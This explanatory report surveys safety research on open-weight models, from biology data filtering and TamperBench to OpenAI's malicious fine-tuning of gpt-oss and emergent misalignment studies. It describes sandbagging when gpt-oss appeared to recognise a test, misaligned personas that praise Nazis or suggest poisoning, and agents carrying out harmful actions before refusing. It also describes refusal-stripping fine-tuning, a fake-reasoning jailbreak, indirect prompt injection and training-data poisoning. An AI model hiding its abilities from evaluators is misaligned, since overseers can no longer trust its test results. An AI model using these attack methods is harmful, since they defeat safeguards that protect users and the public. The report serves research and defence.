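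The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which Llama 3.3 70B compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. About 92% of the documents in the main training data contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then determines which of the remaining documents to remove. It used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model.

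In the main phase of training, which covered 500 billion tokens, the team used the blocklist alone and discarded every document it flagged, or 8.4% of the total. They added the classifier only in one version of the final phase, which covered another 50 billion tokens, and it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The blocklist alone therefore removed a good deal of harmless science, although the models' scores on general knowledge and common sense didn't fall.

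A model can get 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of biology text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still contained much less of this knowledge than an unfiltered model. The researchers estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breakers. This is plausibly because circuit breakers leave most of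 the knowledge in place and only block access to it, so even unrelated training can restore that access.

The protection from filtering fails when somebody puts the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered them well when the abstract came with the question. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract defeated every combination of defences. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker for a model that searches the web by itself. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and that nobody has tested whether large models with the relevant training are also better at this than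 those without it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the model false biology by adding documents rewritten to contain deliberate errors. These did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge depends on precise facts from a small part of the training data, while insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request requires no such facts. Cybersecurity may be harder to filter than biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results also depend on how developers filter, and Casper and colleagues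 cite a test in which filtering did little for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### The price of 10,000 steps

O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The sceptical Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts its cost at about $200. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Anyone seriously trying to build a weapon could easily afford either amount.

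Getting good training data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and hire experts. They used a ready-made collection for their own attacks, but a real attacker would have to assemble one on more dangerous subjects. However, they say researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into a dataset affects the success of an attack.

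Their models were also small, had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. A larger model might learn the missing material in fewer steps, though each step would require more compute. The forum post says that nobody has rigorously studied how resistance changes with model size and treats the question as decisive for the approach.

### TamperBench

Until recently, researchers tested each new defence with their own choice of attacks and measures, which made defences nearly impossible to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, applied the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had protected with published defences, including TAR, circuit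 breakers and latent adversarial training.

Two of the attacks used harmless data, to imitate a customer who weakens a model by accident. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, and one altered its internal representations while it ran. For each model and attack, the software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one whose harmful answers scored highest on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. A result counted only if the model's score on a general test, MMLU-Pro, fell by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search could choose a model that agrees to every request but can do very little. One Qwen model, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

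Every model's StrongREJECT score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that also contain a jailbreak, produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. It averaged 0.84, only slightly higher than ordinary harmful fine-tuning at 0.82. Among the protected models, TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the unprotected model.

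Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two defences left the Llama models barely functional, with MMLU-Pro scores of 7% to 9%, and still did not prevent harmful answers. Results were better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, the harmfulness score on Qwen3 8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every tuned version still scored at least 0.82.

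Smaller trials on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B gave similar results, so the weakness isn't limited to small models. The benchmark covers only defences that rely on refusal, so its results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as among the most popular open-weight ones, which is misleading because they include base models and five research versions.

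### How the safety gap grows with size

TamperBench measures how willing a model is to help after tampering. The danger also depends on what the model knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two. They estimated a model's usable dangerous ability by multiplying its accuracy $a$ on WMDP by $c$, the share of dangerous requests with which it complies. If $a'$ and $c'$ are the values after somebody strips the safeguards, the safety gap is

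$$\text{gap} = a'c' - ac$$

Researchers at FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, before and after stripping their safeguards. Accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and stripping the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while stripped models complied with up to 95%.

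If removing refusals raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest models, the gap is 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. The gap is wider for the largest model because it has more knowledge, even though its refusals are no easier to remove.

The measure is crude, since a model that guessed every answer would score 25% and still show a gap of more than 0.2. WMDP's questions are harmless, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could guide someone through making a weapon, and Dombrowski and colleagues say their estimate may be too high for this reason. They also tested only two model families. But their main practical point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. With safeguards in place, usable dangerous ability stayed roughly constant as the Llama models grew, so a developer who tested only the safeguarded models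 would miss the increase that appears when the safeguards are removed.

Few developers of open-weight models test whether their safeguards survive changes to the weights. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. They also say that no test suite yet covers the full range of possible changes, which includes merging models and deleting parts of them.

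Because no safeguard is permanent, their agenda also covers how developers release models and what happens afterwards. A developer could start with a split release, in which users run most of the model and some layers stay on the developer's server. This would give the developer time to watch for misuse before a full release, but attackers might reconstruct the missing layers, and constant communication with the server would slow the model. After a full release, hidden marks in the weights or statistical comparisons between models could help investigators trace a harmful version to its source.

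### Benefits for closed models

Methods such as TAR have limited value for a company that keeps its weights private. If it sells fine-tuning, it can use safeguards such as data screening, which are imperfect but don't make the model worse at mathematics for every customer. The best argument for built-in resistance in this setting comes from TamperBench's weaker attack, which resembles a customer slipping a few harmful examples into an otherwise harmless dataset.

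Data filtering could also help protect closed models. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have the same freedom as someone who downloads Llama, and the company's classifiers and account bans would no longer help, but the model would still lack the filtered knowledge. The same is true when a jailbreak gets past the classifiers, or when a customer weakens refusals by fine-tuning on ordinary data. Filtering's main weakness is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could make use of this by training a model without sensitive biology and supplying the relevant documents in the prompt only for trusted users. That would not work for an open-weight model, because its developer can't control what people put in the prompt.

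Even so, much of this research tries to reduce a risk that open release creates. The method from Tamirisa and colleagues and RepNoise are both meant to protect models whose weights anyone can change, and a company that never publishes its weights has much less need for such protection. A partial fix for that problem should not be counted as a benefit of openness to closed models. Sirisha Rambhatla, who co-wrote TamperBench, told the University of Waterloo that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models and that such models remain essential to research. Both points are reasonable, but the tests covered only open-weight models.

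The objection applies less to filtering, which is useful for both open-weight and closed models. But filtering research didn't depend on anyone releasing a powerful model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models on public data, and a large AI company could have run the same experiment privately. Still, publishing the filtered and unfiltered models lets outsiders check the result, as Qi and colleagues checked TAR's.

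There is no clear evidence that *Deep Ignorance* led closed developers to start filtering. O'Brien and colleagues report that while the project was under way, several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. None gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked that the filtering worked.

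## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and its testing before and after

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models under a permissive licence. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip, while gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Before the release, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could and asked outsiders to criticise the attempt. Afterwards it paid members of the public to find flaws in the smaller one.

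### Testing the model an attacker could make

OpenAI can't recall or monitor downloaded copies of gpt-oss, so before release it had to judge what an attacker could modify the model to do. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month.

Earlier open releases had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that refusal rates describe only the version the developer published. The five researchers, all at OpenAI, used what they call malicious fine-tuning. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible at biology relevant to weapons, and another at breaking into computer systems. They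 kept the altered models private and published only an outline of the training.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training software, which is probably better than what most attackers would have. OpenAI had already used similar training to remove refusals from closed models, including ChatGPT Agent, so that it could test their underlying abilities, and this technique made gpt-oss easier to assess.

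The subjects came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because they thought the model was too far from the danger level for extra training to matter. A model reaches "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

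To see how dangerous the altered gpt-oss model was in absolute terms, OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its High capability threshold. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a skilled jailbreaker could get from it. OpenAI also compared the altered model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to estimate how much the release would add to what people could already download.

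### Results in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. The expert scores below come from people with doctorates or from specialist baselines, and OpenAI calculated them differently for each test.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss-120b against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point above |
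| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median), 54% (higher baseline) | Below both | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

The first row shows why a worst-case test is needed. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer the questions, while the altered model outscored the experts.

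The paper's summary states that the altered model "underperforms OpenAI o3", which is true only of OpenAI's internal tests taken together. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average. However, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual red-teaming, found it less reliable and less thorough than o3. The gap between the two models was therefore small, and somewhat better training might have closed it.

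The comparison with other open models is more reassuring. On SecureBio's tests, the altered model beat DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing by only about 3 to 5 points, and on most of the internal tests at least one open model already scored close to the released gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, whose worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. This makes it more likely that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do.

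The cybersecurity training achieved much less. One set of tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level challenges, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed any scenario without help.

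These scores count a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

so a model with a 5% chance per attempt would solve the challenge within 12 attempts about 46% of the time. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching open-source code for flaws, but on somebody else's live system they would probably attract attention.

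Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon on a promising approach, and had little to do with hacking ability. A model better at long tasks in general might therefore be considerably more dangerous even without specialist training, which matters for judging the open-weight agents released since.

### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had also tried to limit the hazardous knowledge in gpt-oss by changing its training data. It removed hazardous text with a filter reused from GPT-4o and cut several other biology-related collections by about half. To test whether the cut worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained on the biology data without this cut. The two models have similar general ability, so a successful cut should have left gpt-oss weaker in biology. After the researchers trained both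 models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because a model may learn most of what a large biology collection contains from half of it. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, had tried to remove all the dangerous material. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the GPT-4o filter, and the two OpenAI models may differ in many other ways.

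Wallace and colleagues suggest that if more biology text makes little difference, an attacker may gain little by adding it back. But they did not test the effect of restoring the filtered documents, and they list this among the study's limitations.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang a draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. METR made 17 of the recommendations and has published its own account of how OpenAI responded to them (METR, 2025).

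Several of the changes concerned ProtocolQA. It was the only one of the four biology tests then in use on which o3 had not already passed the expert baseline, so its results mattered a great deal. OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overestimated the models' performance, then reran every model. It also gave the altered model more practice on similar problems, so that a low score would be better evidence of a real limit. Other changes distinguished refusals from inability and clarified what resources the imagined attacker had.

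OpenAI declined to rerun every test with more elaborate software around the model because it expected little gain. Another suggestion was to leave ProtocolQA out of its thresholds because the test covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this because it thought dropping the test would leave a larger gap.

METR was least satisfied with the definition of High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how the altered model compares with o3, but not how far o3 is from the High threshold. The small gap between the two models would matter much less if both were far below that threshold.

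METR's review did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

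The threat model also left out a plausible route to harm. In METR's example, a biology company extensively retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that model and benefit from retraining they could never have done themselves.

### The public challenge on gpt-oss-20b

On the day of the release, OpenAI opened a three-week competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, and offered ten prizes of $50,000 for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b. Under the rules set out in *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), each team could submit up to five findings, with evidence that others could reproduce. Entrants could inspect the weights and activations but not alter them, so the contest covered weaknesses in the released model but not the tampering that Wallace and colleagues had studied.

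The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and included Neel Nanda, who had helped supervise the work on the refusal direction. They scored findings for severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and the quality of the method. The organisers wanted more than ordinary jailbreaks, and their list of topics included deception, sabotage, leaks of private data, and sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

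The contest attracted over 5,900 participants, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's announcement *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Most never submitted anything; Nils Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* puts the number of submissions at more than 600. At the closing workshop, Durner presented work on socially framed requests that got past refusals, leaks from documents supplied to the model, and sandbagging when the model appeared to recognise a test. A team from the Munich centre reached the top 20 with a study of weaknesses in safeguards that rely on the model's reasoning.

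The entry Durner liked best, by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., exploited the same reliance on reasoning. OpenAI trains these models to reason about its safety policies before answering. The attackers wrote fake reasoning of this kind, based on an invented policy, and added it to the user's message. They then trained a classifier on the model's activations and found that the classifier grouped the fake text with the model's own reasoning about policy. They needed the model's weights for this analysis, though the attack itself required only a prompt.

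An independent test gives some support for this explanation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, spent about 15 hours attacking gpt-oss-20b and found it exceptionally resistant to black-box jailbreaks. But when it did comply with a harmful request, its reasoning sometimes referred to a made-up policy.

The fake-reasoning attack also worked on o4-mini, so the contest produced at least one finding that applied to a closed model. It is less clear whether OpenAI changed a closed model as a result. OpenAI researchers helped judge the entries, so the company had the information, but Durner mentions no such change. The organisers described the contest's aim as improving safety tools and benchmarks for the open-source community.

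### A classifier that reads the policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, fine-tuned versions of the original gpt-oss models that classify content for operators enforcing rules on a website or chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models receive a written policy together with the content and reason about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the rules behind the labels, so it has to be retrained when the rules change. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could write a rule about cheating, test it and revise the wording the same day.

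Meta's Llama Guard had accepted custom categories in its instructions since 2023, but it did not write out its reasoning. OpenAI had developed its version internally as Safety Reasoner, which helps protect GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and the video generator Sora 2. In some recent launches, safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computing power. The technique moved from closed systems to open ones, as the worst-case test had.

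OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives scores on three tests. The first applies several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right. The other two report F1, which penalizes both missed harms and false alarms.

| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
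|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The low figures in the first column are partly due to the strict scoring. If there were five policies, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The extra training clearly helped on this test, and the 20-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5. The differences on the public data were small.

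OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every item is slow and expensive. In its own products, it uses small classifiers to decide what Safety Reasoner should examine. Attackers can also study an open classifier in detail, and the algorithms that Claude designed in *Claudini* made gpt-oss-safeguard-20b label some dangerous requests as safe. Attackers might also use the open model to develop attacks on Safety Reasoner, although the models' shared approach doesn't guarantee that those attacks will transfer.

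In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which it described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

### Later tests of jailbreaks and agents

At release, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers to about 98% or more of prompts containing known jailbreaks, about the same as o4-mini. It did worse when a user's message conflicted with the operator's instructions. In one test, it kept those instructions secret 83% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini. But known jailbreaks are an easy test, and the model did far worse against prefilling and the conversational search by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues.

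These tests count harmful text, but OpenAI also designed gpt-oss to work as an agent that uses tools. An agent can do harm by sending a file or making a payment, whatever it says in its reply. To measure this, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built more than 50 simulated versions of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Their benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks, and for each one a program checks whether the harmful action, such as a money transfer, took place. An automated red-teaming agent developed the attacks, and people reviewed them.

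A direct attack is a harmful request from the user. In an indirect attack, the user's request is innocent, but a third party has hidden instructions in an email, a tool or another source that the agent reads. In the main comparison, direct attacks succeeded most often against an agent running the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 59.6%. Indirect attacks succeeded most often against Google's agent software, at 55.7%. Even Anthropic's Claude Code, the most resistant agent, had an attack success rate above 25%.

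Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open models are easier to misuse directly, because these models follow instructions well but are worse at recognising malicious ones. The agents also differ in the software around the model, so the figures are not a ranking of the models themselves. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software often performed the harmful action and then refused. A judge that read only the final reply could have counted those cases as safe.

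OpenAI's worst-case test covered biology and hacking, but not harms such as an agent forwarding confidential files. Forwarding files doesn't require expert knowledge of either subject, so a model can be below OpenAI's High capability threshold in both and still be easy to misuse.

### The comparison with o3 in 2026

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by arguing that even a malicious version would be no more capable than o3, which it had already judged to be below High. That argument can't support the release of an open model stronger than o3. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, so on that estimate an open model would have reached a similar general level between January and July 2026, though its ability in biology might be higher or lower. A model stronger than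 o3 isn't necessarily dangerous, but its developer would need to test it against the danger level itself, which METR complained that OpenAI had not published.

Comparing a new model with existing open models has the opposite problem, because the test gets easier to pass as those models improve. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and the model card used their scores as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. Suppose each new release scores two points above the best existing open model, too small a gain to distinguish from noise. After ten releases the best score has risen 20 points, and every developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also tracking absolute risk.

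OpenAI did not repeat the worst-case test for gpt-oss-safeguard. It reasoned that the August results still applied because it had not trained the new models on any additional biology or cybersecurity data. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a similar test.

In its 2026 tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, FAR.AI got past the models' refusals, as OpenAI had with gpt-oss. But FAR.AI did not train either model to be better at anything dangerous, which was the expensive part of OpenAI's test. An outside group that wanted to do that training might need a budget like that of the attacker OpenAI imagined, and the weights would already be public by the time it had results.

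## Emergent misalignment and the use of small open models by large laboratories

OpenAI deliberately made gpt-oss-120b dangerous, but fine-tuning can also cause misbehaviour that nobody intended. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research organisation, trained models to write insecure computer code. The models then praised the Nazis, and one suggested muffins laced with antifreeze when the researchers wrote that they were fed up with a husband. The team used the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated areas.

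### The insecure-code experiment

According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples. Each example paired an ordinary request, such as writing a function to copy a file, with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the tuned models neutral questions, such as what they wished for or what to do when bored.

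Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives two rates of misaligned answers for GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code, 20% on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. Without that training, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers who ran the experiment chose the eight questions behind the higher figure after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour, but fixed the larger set of 48 in advance. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to how often the fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers.

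In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a member of the team describes the controls. Training on secure code produced no misalignment. Training on insecure code produced almost none when the user in the examples had asked for it and given a reason. The most likely cause is therefore the example of an assistant giving bad code, without saying so, to someone who may rely on it, since flawed code alone is not enough to cause the misalignment.

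The effect also differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues studied. A model trained on insecure code still refused to give a recipe for napalm, but it gave malicious answers to innocent questions far more often than models fine-tuned to stop refusing.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which OpenAI lets customers do without access to the weights. Testing open models mainly showed that the problem wasn't peculiar to OpenAI's models. But outside researchers needed open models to find out what the fine-tuning had changed inside the model.

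### Model organisms

AI safety researchers borrow the term "model organism" from biology for a model that they have deliberately given a flaw to study it. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were poor model organisms because they misbehaved only occasionally and their answers were often incoherent.

Turner and colleagues improved on earlier experiments in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports as training data. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time, and the experiments included models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues summarise these results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

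Turner and colleagues also made the change to the model very small. Ordinary fine-tuning can move every number in a weight matrix $W$. A rank-1 adapter leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two lists of numbers, $b$ and $a$. If $h$ is the activation entering the matrix, the output becomes

$$W'h = Wh + b\,(a \cdot h)$$

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training a rank-one adapter sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The adapter can change the output only through the single number $a \cdot h$, which measures how far the activation $h$ points in one direction, and $b$ determines how that number changes the output. One such adapter on one matrix was enough to cause emergent misalignment, so researchers knew exactly which weights to examine.

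Soligo and others subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal. Adding the resulting direction to a normal model made it misaligned. Removing it made many different misaligned models behave better, which suggests that different kinds of bad data cause some of the same changes inside a model.

A later study, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), compared three models made misaligned by training on medical, financial and sports advice, respectively. They gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside their training subjects. Training also raised the probability that the financial and sports models assigned to the medical model's bad answers, relative to good alternatives. This result supports a common mechanism, though models can behave alike for different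 internal reasons.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and reports only limited evidence that it has a stable internal signature.

### Persona features and persona vectors

OpenAI could study the effect in its own closed models. Wang and colleagues at the company trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every dataset caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

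To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a very long list:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given text. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's strength before and after the bad training, then tested the 1,000 that looked most promising by adding each one's direction to the activations. Ten features strongly affected misalignment.

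Wang and colleagues called the most powerful feature the toxic persona because it responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned versions behave better. Several other features concerned sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. The fine-tuning rewards bad advice, and strengthening a bad character makes such advice more probable, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

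The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. It became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the behavioural test still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

Anthropic used open models to find persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software starts from a plain description of a trait and collects the model's activations with and without that trait. The vector is the difference between the two averages, as with the refusal direction. While the model is answering, a user can add a multiple of the vector to strengthen the trait or subtract one to suppress it. Researchers can also monitor how far the activations move along the vector. This method is simpler than training an autoencoder with millions of features and takes much less compute,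 but someone has to name the trait first.

OpenAI didn't need anyone else's weights for its study, although Wang and colleagues cite Arditi's and Soligo's work in support of their starting hypothesis. Open models helped outside researchers check OpenAI's explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and suppressing them returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million documents from a public training collection for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits OpenAI's account of where the personas come from.

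### Attempts to prevent or reverse it

Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with surprisingly little training. About 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment rate to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The second result is more impressive because health advice is unrelated to code, although the model retrained on it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

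The models in *An Emergent Mirage* also seemed to recover almost at once, but a difference in length between the good and bad examples explained most of the recovery. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. This doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, but it shows how easily a superficial difference in the examples can look like recovery.

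A second worry is that the misbehaviour may only be hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies: mixing harmless data into the bad data, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting openly asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompt, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and avoids it otherwise. All three remedies could make a model look well behaved on ordinary questions while leaving it broadly misaligned on prompts that resembled the training data. OpenAI's rates of 0.1% and 0.5% might not reflect misalignment of this kind.

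The obvious remedy with persona vectors is to subtract the vector for the unwanted trait. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes Anthropic's study as finding vectors that can mitigate the effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping fine-tuning earlier. They saved copies of open models during fine-tuning and found that the models learned most of the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, with no significant broad misalignment. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, they could avoid it and keep at least 90% of the skill. They had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate instead, which removed most of the misalignment.

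### Clean data that strengthens a poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which harmless data strengthened the effect of harmful data, rather than diluting it as one would expect. Clarke worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and most of the experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. They then added to the training data 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise, even though no training example contained a German word.

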